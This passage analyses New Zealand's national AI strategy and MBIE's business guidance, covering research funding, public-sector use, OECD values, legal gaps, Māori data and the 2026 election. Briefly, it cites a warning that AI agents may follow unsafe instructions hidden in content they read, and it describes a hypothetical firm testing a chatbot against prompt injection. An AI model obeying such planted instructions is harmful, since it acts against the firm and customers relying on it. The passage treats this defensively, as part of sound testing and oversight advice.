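The government's figures so far cover only take-up. Cameron Brewer, the small business minister, described the feedback as encouraging, but the September release does not report hours saved, money earned or how many roadmaps led to a working system. Those results may come later, since MBIE has a monitoring and evaluation framework for the pilot. Owners who volunteer and put up their own money are probably keener and better organised than most, so the evaluation will have to allow for that. Comparing their firms with similar ones that did not take part would be much more reliable than asking participants whether they were satisfied.

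Less intensive support has reached more small firms. The Regional Business Partner Network paid part of the cost for about 650 businesses to attend AI-related courses between July 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026 the government announced $82,000 for an AI tool at Business Mentors New Zealand and $400,000 to extend the AcceleratorNZ programme to more than 500 additional businesses. AcceleratorNZ uses AI to analyse a company's data and recommend improvements, but the improvements need not involve AI. Neither of these two measures is quite support for adopting AI.

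### Up to $70 million for AI research

In the January announcement, Reti also said that the government was investing up to $70 million over seven years "through our AI strategy". The July 2025 text doesn't include this sum, only a plan for a research organisation whose work would include AI. That organisation is now the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology, and the $70 million is for an AI research platform there. The funding is separate from the $71 million for magnets and materials.

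Indian Weekender's *New Zealand to Invest NZ$70m in AI Research Platform*, which draws on a report by Research Professional News, reports that the $70 million comes from funds the government had already earmarked for the institute, so it was not extra money for science. It is at most $10 million a year, less than 1% of the $1.2 billion that the government puts into science, innovation and technology annually. The $122 million in New Zealand Government's *New Science Investment Plan to drive economic growth and prosperity* (2026) is a gradual shift of existing science funding towards advanced technologies. It includes money already committed to the institute, so the two figures can't simply be added together.

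According to MBIE's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology*, the institute invited proposals between 23 October and 20 November 2025 for research that suits national priorities and leads to commercial results. Researchers submitted more than 100 concepts, according to MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform*. The institute then asked a smaller group for detailed proposals. It intended to fund one but kept the right to fund several or none, and it expected the AI research platform to be running in July 2026.

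It appears to have missed that date. On 18 August, the New Zealand Government's *Permanent Chair appointed to New Zealand Institute of Advanced Technology* (2026) still described the institute's task as "to formally assess opportunities in artificial intelligence". Three days later, the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology launches in Auckland* (2026) listed the $71 million as committed and AI as work in progress, without naming a host for the AI platform. Until the institute picks a host, the $70 million is the maximum it might spend.

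### Leading by example

Reti told Cabinet that the government's role was to put the right policy settings in place, communicate its plans and lead by example in the public sector. The OECD gave New Zealand 0.48 on its 2025 Digital Government Index, down 0.02 from 2023, against an average of 0.70. New Zealand was below average on all six dimensions. The index covers much more than AI, so MBIE's own conduct is a more direct test of whether the government is leading by example.

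In March 2026, MBIE dropped its internal AI policy, which set rules for the ministry's own staff. It has not withdrawn the national strategy.

In the same month, the ministry ran its small trial of AI-drafted ministerial letters. Seven people used Copilot to write drafts, which staff then checked. Pennington reports that the assessment found significant efficiency benefits as long as people controlled and reviewed the work. It also found drafts with made-up content, material outside the minister's portfolio, the wrong tone and unfilled placeholders. Most reviewers accepted the first draft or changed it only slightly. The assessment warned that this raised the risk of errors, yet it relied on a "robust" human review step to contain them. These findings are in tension, because review catches errors only if reviewers pay attention.

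The assessment, a joint study with Victoria University of Wellington, recommended that new staff go without AI for their first six months so that they learn the work. It also recommended extending AI within 12 to 24 months and considering it for briefings and Cabinet paper drafts. MBIE told RNZ that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them.

An AI Council within the ministry asked for the internal policy around May 2025, and a group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. Staff and their union, the Public Service Association, made almost 90 submissions. MBIE then decided to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. Its reasoning resembles the government's case against a separate AI law, and could be sound if the existing oversight covers the issues staff raised, such as how the ministry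 assesses risk and who approves new uses. MBIE has not shown that it does, and the union said in December that it had heard nothing since its submission in January.

MBIE has set an example of using AI, but a poorer one of governing it, even though its own guidance asks firms to think through governance and keep people involved in decisions. It has since begun early tests of AI agents on the same ministerial letters. These agents can carry out several steps of a task with less supervision.

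## Applying the strategy's standard of responsible use

The government wants firms to use AI responsibly as well as confidently. It judges responsible use by a set of international values and by New Zealand's existing laws.

### Five values and the laws behind them

The values come from the OECD AI Principles, which MBIE says 42 countries have agreed to. There are five of them. AI should bring benefits that are widely shared and environmentally sustainable, and it should respect human rights and democracy, which includes treating people fairly and protecting their privacy. Systems should be safe, secure and reliable. The organisations behind them should be open about using AI and able to explain its results, which is known as explainability, and they should answer for how their systems work.

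MBIE treats these values as a guide to how existing law applies to AI. They don't bind firms directly, and MBIE says that adopting them needs no "additional regulatory overlay". For example, a lender that scores applicants with AI must follow the Privacy Act when it handles their details and the Human Rights Act when it decides whom to refuse, but it doesn't need a licence from an AI regulator.

This light-touch approach works best for values protected by statute, such as privacy and fairness. Explainability has much weaker legal backing. MBIE's *Governance and accountability*, part of the business guidance, lists laws that firms should check, but none is included for the purpose of making a company explain how its software reached a decision. People can use the Official Information Act to get such an explanation from a government agency, but the Act doesn't cover private companies. A rejected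 loan applicant can ask to see the personal information the lender holds about them, but this may not reveal how the software weighed it.

The strategy mentions the loss of human oversight of critical decisions, as well as businesses' worries about privacy, security and bias. A separate case study covers the misuse of Māori cultural knowledge, especially when developers train AI models on it without consent.

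MBIE does not discuss the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. It comes closest when it promises to support international work that improves global security or protects people from harmful or negligent uses of AI. A strategy about business adoption can reasonably leave that subject to another document, but MBIE doesn't refer to one.

Firms that use AI agents to send emails or change records already face a small version of the control problem. business.govt.nz's *Know your privacy responsibilities* warns that agents may follow unsafe instructions hidden in the content they read, and that their actions can be hard to undo or trace.

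### The three parts of the business guidance

The business guidance is for firms of any size, including sole traders and non-profits. In *About this guidance*, MBIE advises them to treat each risk in proportion to its likelihood, size and context, and lets them decide which parts of the guidance apply.

The first part is about purpose. MBIE's *Understanding your 'why' for Artificial Intelligence* advises a firm to look for repetitive, rule-based work, check that the intended use is lawful, and weigh costs and benefits, including indirect ones such as environmental impact. It also suggests trying a system in a "sandbox", a test environment isolated from the firm's real operations.

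The second part covers business foundations: governance, buying, cybersecurity, privacy and staff training. Its most useful scenario involves three invented companies that sell smart thermostats. Each separately buys the same AI pricing tool, which pools their private data and recommends prices. Prices rise together even when demand is low. Although the companies never spoke to each other, they face an investigation for cartel conduct, which is a criminal offence. The Commerce Act already covers this situation, so no AI law is needed.

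The third part deals with matters specific to AI systems, such as training data, testing and human review. On copyright, MBIE's *Data and modelling* suggests that firms license material or choose models trained only on licensed work. It also describes BigBuild, a fictional construction firm that uses AI to rank job applicants. Half of the 50 applicants are women, but only three of the ten shortlisted are. The firm finds that the tool learned from past hiring decisions and marks down career gaps and words more common in women's CVs. It apologises, pauses the tool and works with the supplier to retrain it.

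BigBuild had a person review every shortlisted application, but that reviewer could not reinstate good candidates whom the tool had already filtered out. The shortlist alone was weak evidence of bias, since random selection would produce three or fewer women about one time in seven. The bias became clear when BigBuild compared rejected applications with successful ones, a check that firms should make before anyone complains. MBIE presents the outcome as a missed diversity goal, but a real employer could also face a sex discrimination claim under the Human Rights Act.

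### An invented example: a chatbot for customers

Suppose a heat-pump installer with 12 staff wants a website chatbot to answer questions when the office is closed. The firm and all its figures are invented.

The first step is to establish the chatbot's purpose. Staff spend five minutes on each of 40 routine enquiries a week, and their time costs $40 an hour. A chatbot that handled every enquiry would save about $6,900 a year. Each year, the subscription would cost $1,800 and an hour of weekly checking about $2,100, leaving a gain of roughly $3,000. If the chatbot could handle only half the enquiries, the firm would lose about $400 a year. The owner decides on a three-month trial and limits the chatbot to opening hours, service areas, product questions and booking requests. It may not quote prices or decide warranty claims.

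Next, the owner gives the chatbot the product manuals but no access to customer files. The chatbot still has to collect a name, phone number and address for each booking request, so the firm will handle personal information through it. The owner chooses a business account, turns off the setting that lets the supplier use chats to improve its product, and asks where the supplier stores chats and for how long.

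Staff test the chatbot on 100 old enquiries, using a page with no connection to the firm's other systems. MBIE's *Supporting capabilities* suggests this kind of isolated trial. The chatbot gets 96 right. Three of the errors are about opening hours, but in the fourth it tells a customer to take the cover off a unit and check the wiring. The accuracy rate does not reflect how dangerous that answer is. The firm sets the chatbot to pass all electrical faults to a person and runs the test again. Staff also try to trick it with typed instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. MBIE leaves the firm to decide when the results are good enough.

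After launch, customers see a label identifying the chatbot as an AI system. A staff member reads every conversation for the first month and takes over complaints and refunds. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends systems that staff can pause or override, so the owner makes sure anyone in the office can switch the chatbot off.

The owner also decides in advance when to stop using the chatbot. The firm takes it offline if it gives unsafe advice or reveals a customer's details, and drops it after the trial if it handles fewer than 23 enquiries a week, the break-even point. The old contact form stays ready as a replacement. MBIE's *Quickstart*, a one-page summary for firms using AI tools, advises businesses to plan for faults and for a decision to stop.

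| Decision | Voluntary steps | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare costs and benefits; start with a trial | Use the chatbot only for lawful purposes |
| Customer data | Choose a business account; keep customer files separate | Have a privacy officer; keep personal information secure; check its accuracy before use; follow the limits on sending it overseas |
| Answers to customers | Label the chatbot as AI; explain how to complain | Avoid misleading customers; honour consumer guarantees |
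| Testing | Run an isolated trial with old enquiries | No test specific to AI |
| Human review | Read conversations; pass complaints to staff | No rule specific to AI |
| Stopping | Set limits in advance; keep a replacement ready | Report privacy breaches when the Privacy Act requires it |

The voluntary steps help the firm meet its legal duties. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that the firm owes nothing for a broken heat pump because the manufacturer's warranty has expired. The Consumer Guarantees Act may still entitle the customer to a remedy, and the firm may have breached the Fair Trading Act by giving misleading information. No law required the firm to test the chatbot, but a test could have caught the error. Labelling the chatbot is also voluntary, but a firm that passed it off as a person could be misleading its customers.

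The advice changes if the firm wants the chatbot to handle repairs for an iwi (tribal) housing provider. When AI work involves Māori data or iwi, business.govt.nz recommends pausing after a small pilot. Before expanding, the firm should set up Māori governance and agree on the purpose, who can see the information and how people can raise concerns. This advice is also voluntary, but the Privacy Act would still protect each tenant's personal information.

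### Gaps in the law and low public trust

The light-touch approach relies on existing laws, so it shares any gaps in them. In MBIE's Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner called for an updated Privacy Act, citing known regulatory gaps that put New Zealand behind its peers in AI readiness, but saw no need for AI-specific regulation "at this stage".

Reti answers in the same paper that the government can update existing laws, based on evidence, to support innovation or provide guardrails. He and the Commissioner therefore agree on the method and differ mainly over urgency. The strategy sets no date for a review and does not specify what evidence would trigger one. The Commissioner's argument is stronger, because a government that prefers existing laws to a new one has more reason to check that they work.

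The Commissioner also cited a survey by the University of Melbourne and the advisory firm KPMG, which asked people in 47 countries about their attitudes to AI. New Zealanders were the least likely to report high acceptance of AI, and four in five did not consider current regulation adequate. Evans (2025), a partner at KPMG in New Zealand, adds in *Data and AI governance* that they were the least excited about AI, and that 61% said their organisation used it, compared with 77% globally. According to the Marketing Association, 34% of New Zealanders trust AI and 44% think its risks outweigh its benefits.

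The Cabinet paper also cites a 2024 survey by the research company Ipsos, which ranked New Zealand second of 32 countries for concern about AI products and services.

These surveys measure opinion, so they can't show whether the law is inadequate. Some respondents may not know that the Privacy Act already applies to AI, and better public information would help them, but others may know and still want stronger protection. MBIE expects the government's support for AI to increase "social licence", meaning public acceptance. That seems optimistic when most people are complaining about the rules and the government is saying it plans no AI law.

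### Ethical objections and business support

Andrew Lensen, the AI lecturer who requested the strategy's drafts, argues that it neglects ethical and social risks. RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) reports that other critics called it "worryingly light" on ethics and a "dangerous path forward" when MBIE published it. The strategy names several risks, but it devotes far more space to opportunities and leaves most of the practical advice to the business guidance. It also contains little about harms that no single firm can manage, such as widespread job losses.

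Inside Government reports that Reti defended the government's approach by saying that existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights law will manage the risks, and that the guidance will help businesses use AI safely. This is a good answer for a chatbot that misleads a customer, but a weaker one for job losses, because those laws were not designed to deal with a shift in the demand for labour.

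RNZ also reported that the business sector was enthusiastic about the strategy, and there is a sound case for that view. Small firms already have to understand privacy and consumer law, and a separate AI statute would give them more rules to learn, perhaps with definitions that date quickly. Laws that don't depend on a particular technology can apply to a new tool on the day a firm buys it, as MBIE's thermostat scenario shows. The law firm AJ Park expected businesses to welcome the government's initiative but warned that some uncertainty would remain (*New Zealand issues long-awaited guidance for businesses on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Outside business, Adrian Clark, a design academic at the University of Canterbury, told the Science Media Centre that the strategy takes a "sensible approach".

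Businesses can support a light touch and still want clearer rules, as small firms in Xero's survey did.

Lensen co-wrote *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, a white paper that supports calls for more regulation of AI's broader harms but argues that the right basic laws for government use of AI already exist. One section, *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, compares the public service's AI guidance with MBIE's advice to businesses and ranks MBIE's among the best available, so a reader can accept Lensen's criticism of the strategy and still use MBIE's guidance.

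### Māori data and the Treaty of Waitangi

The strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi (te Tiriti o Waitangi), the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. People MBIE consulted in April 2025 had asked for more attention to Treaty obligations and Māori data sovereignty, so officials knew about the concern before they finished the text.

Taiuru (2025), a specialist in Māori data and AI ethics, pointed out that the strategy leaves out both the Treaty and the principles of Māori data sovereignty. MBIE does acknowledge the loss of data sovereignty as a risk. Its case study describes Māori knowledge and data as taonga (treasures) and says Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, is exploring ways to prevent commercial misuse. But the strategy does not say what control Māori should have.

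Taiuru, who also chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory panel, told the Science Media Centre that strategies often leave out the Treaty, but that it and other legal instruments still protect Māori rights despite the omission. One example is the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which has a Treaty clause and guides Stats NZ's work.

It does matter for what the government expects of itself, because the Treaty's duties fall mainly on the Crown. In a July 2024 note quoted in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*, Treasury said that the Crown has a duty of "active protection" towards Māori interests in taonga, including language and knowledge, and warned that generative AI could create a risk of commercial exploitation. A year later, MBIE could have explained how the government would meet that duty while encouraging firms to adopt AI.

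Firms can find clearer guidance in data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI*, which advises them to involve Māori early, get explicit permission before training AI on Māori data, and have an exit plan in case a tool causes problems. It also recognises that many Māori see data as belonging to their family or tribe as well as to themselves. The Privacy Act mainly covers information about identifiable individuals, so a firm could comply with it and still use a tribe's collective knowledge in a way the tribe rejects.

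AI Forum New Zealand, the industry's peak body, also goes further than the strategy. Its *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand* lists honouring the Treaty among the starting points for responsible AI.

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, which does data work for a group of iwi leaders, released its own framework for protecting Māori data in AI. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga urged government agencies to add the framework to their policies so that AI systems don't perpetuate bias and discrimination.

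### Alternatives and the 2026 election

The main political alternative in 2026 was Labour's plan for an AI office, a regulator and copyright rules. The Greens had their own plan, and academics called for a national AI office. Such an office could do work that the strategy gives to no one in particular, such as finding gaps across privacy, consumer and employment law, but it would not in itself give people new rights. An office with no powers could coexist with the strategy's light-touch approach, while a regulator that could set binding rules would clearly break from it.

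The general election on 7 November did not settle which approach will win. Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) reports that the governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats: 40 for National, 13 for ACT and 12 for New Zealand First. According to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party, which won seven seats, to stay in power. The other parties, including Opportunity, also have 65 seats in total, so Labour could not pass an AI law without help from one of the governing parties.

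Luxon said the negotiations would be "challenging" and could take time, according to AFP's *New Zealand PM Luxon loses majority, centrists now kingmakers* (2026). CNA's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority in final election* (2026) reports that New Zealand will have to hold another election if they fail. As of early December no new government had taken office, so the 2024 decision to rely on existing law still stands.
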